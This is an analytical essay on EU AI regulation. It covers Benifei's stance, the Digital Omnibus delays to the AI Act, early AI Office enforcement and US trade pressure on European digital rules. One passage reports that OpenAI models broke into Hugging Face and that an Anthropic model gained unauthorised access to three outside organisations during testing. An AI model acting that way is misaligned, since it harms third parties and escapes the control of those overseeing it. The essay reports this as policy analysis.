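Benifei told the Parliament on 25 November that digital space would have rules in any case, and that the choice was whether big technology companies or democratic institutions wrote them. He supported less bureaucracy for start-ups and smaller companies, and more staff and expertise for the AI Office. He objected to delays, reduced transparency and weaker data protection. He warned that Europe could go "from omnibus to omnibus" without becoming more competitive, because it had not made the necessary choices on investment and capital markets.

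Benifei's distinction between simplification and deregulation fits some of the package well. Shorter paperwork for a medium-sized company makes a duty easier to meet, while ending registration removes a duty and makes it harder for outsiders to check the provider's judgement. The AI Office's wider role was close to what he had asked for.

The delay is a harder case. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, and technical standards are supposed to define that for engineers. The standards were late, so a company facing the August 2026 deadline would have had to guess how to comply, which is a good reason to wait. But a job applicant rejected by a faulty system loses the Act's protection for another sixteen months, whatever the reason for the delay.

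European causes seem enough to explain most of the Omnibus. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed excessive regulation, and in October 2025 national leaders called for "further ambitious simplification packages". Many governments also weren't ready to enforce the rules. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline for doing so was the previous August, according to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

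European companies pushed in the same direction, and sometimes further. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms operators, wanted high-risk rules to start a year after the standards were ready. SME United, a small-business association, also wanted to tie the deadlines to standards and guidance. Smaller companies that answered the Commission's consultation asked more for help complying than for changes to the law, which is closer to Benifei's position.

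American companies lobbied as well. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 instead of dates that depended on standards. Legislators chose those dates, but CCIA's lobbying may not have been the reason. The dates were already the outer limits in the Commission's proposal, and fixed dates are easier for everyone to plan around. CCIA also asked for a year's grace before existing systems had to mark AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six months, and the final law gave four.

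The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature". This makes its motives harder to judge, because an assessment would have had to compare the alternatives. It did estimate that the new high-risk timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, which is modest for such a controversial delay.

The strongest reason to doubt that American pressure was the main cause is that the Omnibus mostly delayed high-risk duties, while the American government had aimed its most specific criticism at the Code and the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties affect many European manufacturers, employers and software firms. The Commission may still have hoped that a general loosening would please the Americans, but delaying these duties was an odd way to answer their main complaint.

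### The law as adopted

The delay had broad support in the Parliament. Two committees approved their joint position in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The committees and the national governments both wanted to restore a simplified form of registration, which addressed some of the criticism about transparency. The EU's institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most high-risk duties would have started.

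| Rule | Date as first enacted | Date under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
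| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the final changes. Benifei lost on the delay, but the amended Act is stricter than the original in a few places.

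### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures, impose fines and require a provider to take a model off the market. These powers matter most to large American developers, and the Commission did not ask legislators to postpone them. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

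The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly received requests.

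Two incidents soon gave the AI Office a harder case. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, 高 reports, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

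By 6 December the Commission had gone no further than these requests and was still assessing the replies, a spokesperson said. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The Commission has at least been willing to question leading American companies, but a request for information commits it to little. A large fine would be a much better test of whether it is holding back for fear of Washington.

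A legal problem could also stop the Commission from acting. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. Article 55 supports that argument because it also covers risks from a model's development. If the Commission drops the cases over the research exemption, that will be weak evidence about the effect of American pressure.

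## Whether concessions would end the pressure

On 26 March 2025, Benifei told Fortune that it would be "very naive" to think Europe could make the Trump administration happy by weakening the Code of Practice, "because it would never be enough". Taken literally, this prediction is almost impossible to disprove, because Europe could always have conceded more. A more useful version is that if Europe gives the administration something it wants on digital rules, the administration will keep pressing for more. If Europe met a specific demand and the threats on that subject then stopped, that would be evidence against Benifei. If American officials repeat a demand that Europe has refused, that is weak evidence in his favour. Even if he is right that concessions won't end the pressure, he could be wrong to oppose them, since they might at least bring lower tariffs.

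### What Benifei wanted instead

A week before the Fortune interview, Benifei had warned that the EU's rulebooks could not be bargaining chips in tariff talks, as Pandiello reported in *US tariff talks can't involve bargaining over EU rules, lawmaker Benifei says* (2025). He urged the Commission to keep digital regulation out of the negotiations. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior Commission trade official, was more flexible and said the EU was ready to discuss companies' costs. It would be hard to discuss those costs for long without also discussing the rules that cause them.

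On 1 April, the day before Trump announced his tariffs, Benifei told the Parliament that Europe should prepare retaliatory duties and perhaps favour European goods in some purchasing. He said escalation was in nobody's interest, but that Europe needed "to use the language of force" (in the translation Partei des Fortschritts published) to negotiate as an equal. He accused Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, of offering a "ridiculous justification" for Vance's attacks on Europeans. Meloni is his political opponent in Italy, and her call for calm was a defensible way to approach a negotiation.

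Benifei said that by 9 July, American tariffs affected 70% of European goods. He said that unless a first agreement substantially revised them, the EU should retaliate immediately against services as well as goods. American technology companies mostly sell services in Europe, so retaliation against goods alone would barely affect them. But Europe depends on many of those services, so it would bear some of the cost.

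Benifei's strategy fits his prediction that nothing will satisfy the administration. If he is right, Europe's best option may be to give the United States more to lose by continuing the pressure.

Benifei still wanted to negotiate, and he kept talking to Americans who disagreed with him. On 14 and 15 June 2025 he co-chaired a meeting of European and American legislators in Warsaw with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to the European Parliament, eleven of its members and seven members of the House of Representatives took part. In January 2026 his delegation discussed AI and digital regulation with Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU. The legislators later met again in Nicosia and adopted a joint statement. The ECR Group's *ECR MEPs Kanko and Mularczyk* welcomed the statement's commitment to practical cooperation.

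### The trade agreement of 2025

Von der Leyen and Trump reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the two sides published the terms on 21 August. Under the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), the United States would tax most European goods at its ordinary tariff rate or 15%, whichever was higher. The total tariff on a product with an ordinary rate of 4% would therefore be 15%, not 19%. The EU intended to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods. It also planned to buy $750 billion of American energy through 2028, at least $40 billion of American AI chips and much more American military equipment.

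The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act. Velliet reports that the negotiators deliberately left the latter two out of the talks. Both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" without defining "unjustified", so American officials and the Commission could disagree about whether the promise covered the Digital Markets Act. The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which, according to Velliet, telecoms operators wanted and the technology giants opposed.

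The Commission mostly did what Benifei had asked on digital rules, but it bargained over other laws. It promised to address American concerns about the EU's deforestation law and to be more flexible about its carbon border levy. It also promised to propose changes to the law that makes large companies check for abuses in their supply chains, including the part on civil liability.

In the Parliament on 10 September, Benifei said that "no agreement can be based on coercion and threats" and that Europeans could not accept this one as it stood. He wanted to add an expiry date so that the EU could renegotiate, protect steel and aluminium from 50% tariffs, and obtain exemptions for farm products and wine. Taken literally, his principle would rule out any deal made under the threat of tariffs, but his proposals were more practical and would have amended the deal rather than rejected it. He also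 acknowledged that the Commission had faced a very difficult task, and blamed some governments, including Italy's, for undermining it.

### Threats after the agreement

Trump made new threats within a week of the joint statement. Velliet recounts that on 26 August Trump threatened tariffs on countries that "attack our incredible American tech companies" and restrictions on their access to American technology, including advanced chips. The EU had just said it would buy billions of dollars' worth of those chips.

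The Commission had also tried small concessions on timing. According to Velliet, it delayed fines on Apple and Meta in April 2025, as trade talks were about to begin. In September the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up a fine on Google against the advice of the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, as Fortnam reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (2025). That law lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair to American business. The delays achieved very little, but they only postponed the fines, so they are a poor test of what a real concession would have done.

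Steel is a better example for Benifei. The agreement left American tariffs on European steel and aluminium at 50%, according to Thompson Hine's *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025). Velliet notes that, in theory, these tariffs had nothing to do with technology. But in November Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the EU would have to relax its digital rules if it wanted relief. He also wanted it to "solve" its cases against Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Šefčovič refused the following month, telling Bloomberg in *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025) that Europe would "protect our tech sovereignty".

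Washington then threatened European companies and punished individuals. In December the Office of the US Trade Representative said it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named several European companies, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. On 23 December the State Department banned five people from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from organisations that work against disinformation and online hate. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of belonging to a "global censorship industrial complex".

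The European Commission (2025) condemned the bans and said it would defend its "regulatory autonomy" if necessary. The Parliament's leaders said Breton's work on the Digital Services Act was the only reason for his ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament blasts US over visa ban on former Commissioner Breton*. The bans came less than three weeks after the Commission fined X under that law.

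In January 2026 the European Parliament's trade committee postponed its vote on the tariff deal because Trump had threatened European countries over Greenland, according to the Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*. Changing European digital law could not have settled that dispute.

Trump later warned that he would raise tariffs on European cars from 15% to 25% if the EU didn't implement the deal by 4 July, according to NFFS's *EU Parliament Approves Legislation Implementing U.S.-EU Turnberry Trade Framework*. The EU gave its final approval on 25 June. The next day Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country with a digital services tax, a tax on large technology firms' local revenue. He said this would "supersede Trade Deals", according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026). This threat is probably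 the strongest evidence for Benifei's prediction, because the EU had just met an American demand before the deadline. The deal didn't cover national taxes, but its main benefit for Europe was supposed to be a tariff ceiling. On 1 July Benifei called on Europe to reject the threats and leave digital taxes alone, according to Italpress' *Ue-Usa, Benifei "Respingere minacce Trump, tasse su digitale non si toccano"* (2026).

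France made a partial concession on its digital tax in late 2025, when it dropped a planned increase after pressure from Congress and the administration, Velliet reports. In June 2026 Trump still threatened a 100% tariff on French champagne and wine, as the Chinese business journalist 冯 describes in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (2026). Trump wanted France to abolish the tax. The partial concession didn't satisfy him, but this doesn't show that a complete one would have failed.

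### Demands about the AI Act and about other laws

In these threats, American officials mostly objected to the Digital Services Act, competition cases and digital taxes, and never singled out the AI Act. In 2026 they paid more attention to the Digital Markets Act. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in April that Washington was discussing that law with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). In July, American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into both platform laws (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

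Trump announced a Section 301 investigation on 24 July, the day after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

This complicates the test of Benifei's prediction, which was about AI rules. The softer parts of the Code and the delays in the Digital Omnibus may have satisfied Washington on AI, leading it to move on to other laws, which would count partly against him. But the AI Act had never been the main complaint of most American officials. Their harshest reactions tended to follow fines, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

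Lutnick made his demand within a week of the Commission proposing the Omnibus, which suggests at least that loosening the AI Act earned Europe no goodwill on other issues. If the Commission had hoped to protect the platform laws by giving way on AI, it failed, though it had plenty of other reasons for the Omnibus.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, instead blames the continued pressure on the EU, which it says keeps fining American companies and has kept thresholds in the Digital Markets Act that mostly catch American firms (*Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301*, 2026). If ITIF is right, the pressure continues because the EU has not conceded, and changing those thresholds might reduce it. The EU kept both platform laws, so nobody has tested this. But ITIF can't promise that Trump would stop there, and his threat to override signed trade deals makes it harder to believe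 that he would.

### The case for compromise

Defenders of the 2025 agreement could support it without believing it would satisfy Trump. The Commission said the joint statement would help restore "stability and predictability" for businesses and citizens, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU, US publish Joint Statement on transatlantic trade and investment*. Benifei told the Parliament that Manfred Weber, the EPP's president, was unconvinced by the deal but thought Europe had to support it out of a sense of responsibility. Von der Leyen wrote "A deal is a deal" after the final vote in June 2026.

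European exporters had good reason to want a deal. A 15% tariff on a car worth €30,000 at the American border is €4,500, and a 25% tariff is €7,500. The manufacturer must absorb the extra €3,000, raise the price or sell fewer cars. Exporters can also pay for disputes that don't involve them. Velliet reports that French wine and spirits producers campaigned against a higher digital tax because they feared American retaliation.

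Europe also relies on the United States for its defence. Velliet cites a report that Vance suggested America could withdraw support for NATO if Europe tried to regulate X. European retaliation against American services would not reduce that risk, and might increase it. This is a serious weakness in a strategy of negotiating from strength, at least until Europe can defend itself with much less American help.

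Some of the changes Washington wanted were also popular with European companies. In July 2025, around 50 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to Velliet. If a delay helps European firms more than it harms the people the law protects, Europe should delay, whether or not that satisfies Trump. Benifei's prediction is an argument only against changes made to please Trump.

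Some evidence suggests that deals bring lower tariffs. In November 2026 the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies over industrial overcapacity. The EU's proposed rate was 15%, the same as the ceiling agreed in 2025. Greer said that India's rate would be 17% with a trade deal and 25% without one, as 冯 reports in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (2026). India had already repealed its digital tax, which suggests that a digital concession alone gains a country little. Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, said Trump still aimed to use tariffs to force more concessions from trading partners.

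Lange had nevertheless led the Parliament's negotiations on the law that put the 2025 deal into effect. He called the deal "unbalanced and unfair" but said the Parliament had secured a safety net, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament approves EU US tariff deal branded unbalanced and unfair* (2026). The Commission may suspend the arrangement if the United States keeps higher duties on European steel and aluminium products after the end of 2026. The deal expires on 31 December 2029 unless the EU renews it. The Parliament had originally wanted it to end in March 2028, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The European Parliament backs unpopular U.S. trade deal*. Benifei had asked for an expiry date and protection for steel, so the compromise gave him part of what he wanted. The Parliament approved the law by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's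 *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas* (2026).

Nobody can know what full resistance would have achieved. Retaliation might have persuaded Trump to back down, or it might have led to a trade war that cost Europe far more than the agreement did. A US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 makes it even harder to compare resistance with concession, because it struck down many of the tariffs that the EU had bargained to reduce. Europe would have gained from that ruling whether or not it had conceded, although the administration soon began replacing those tariffs under other laws.
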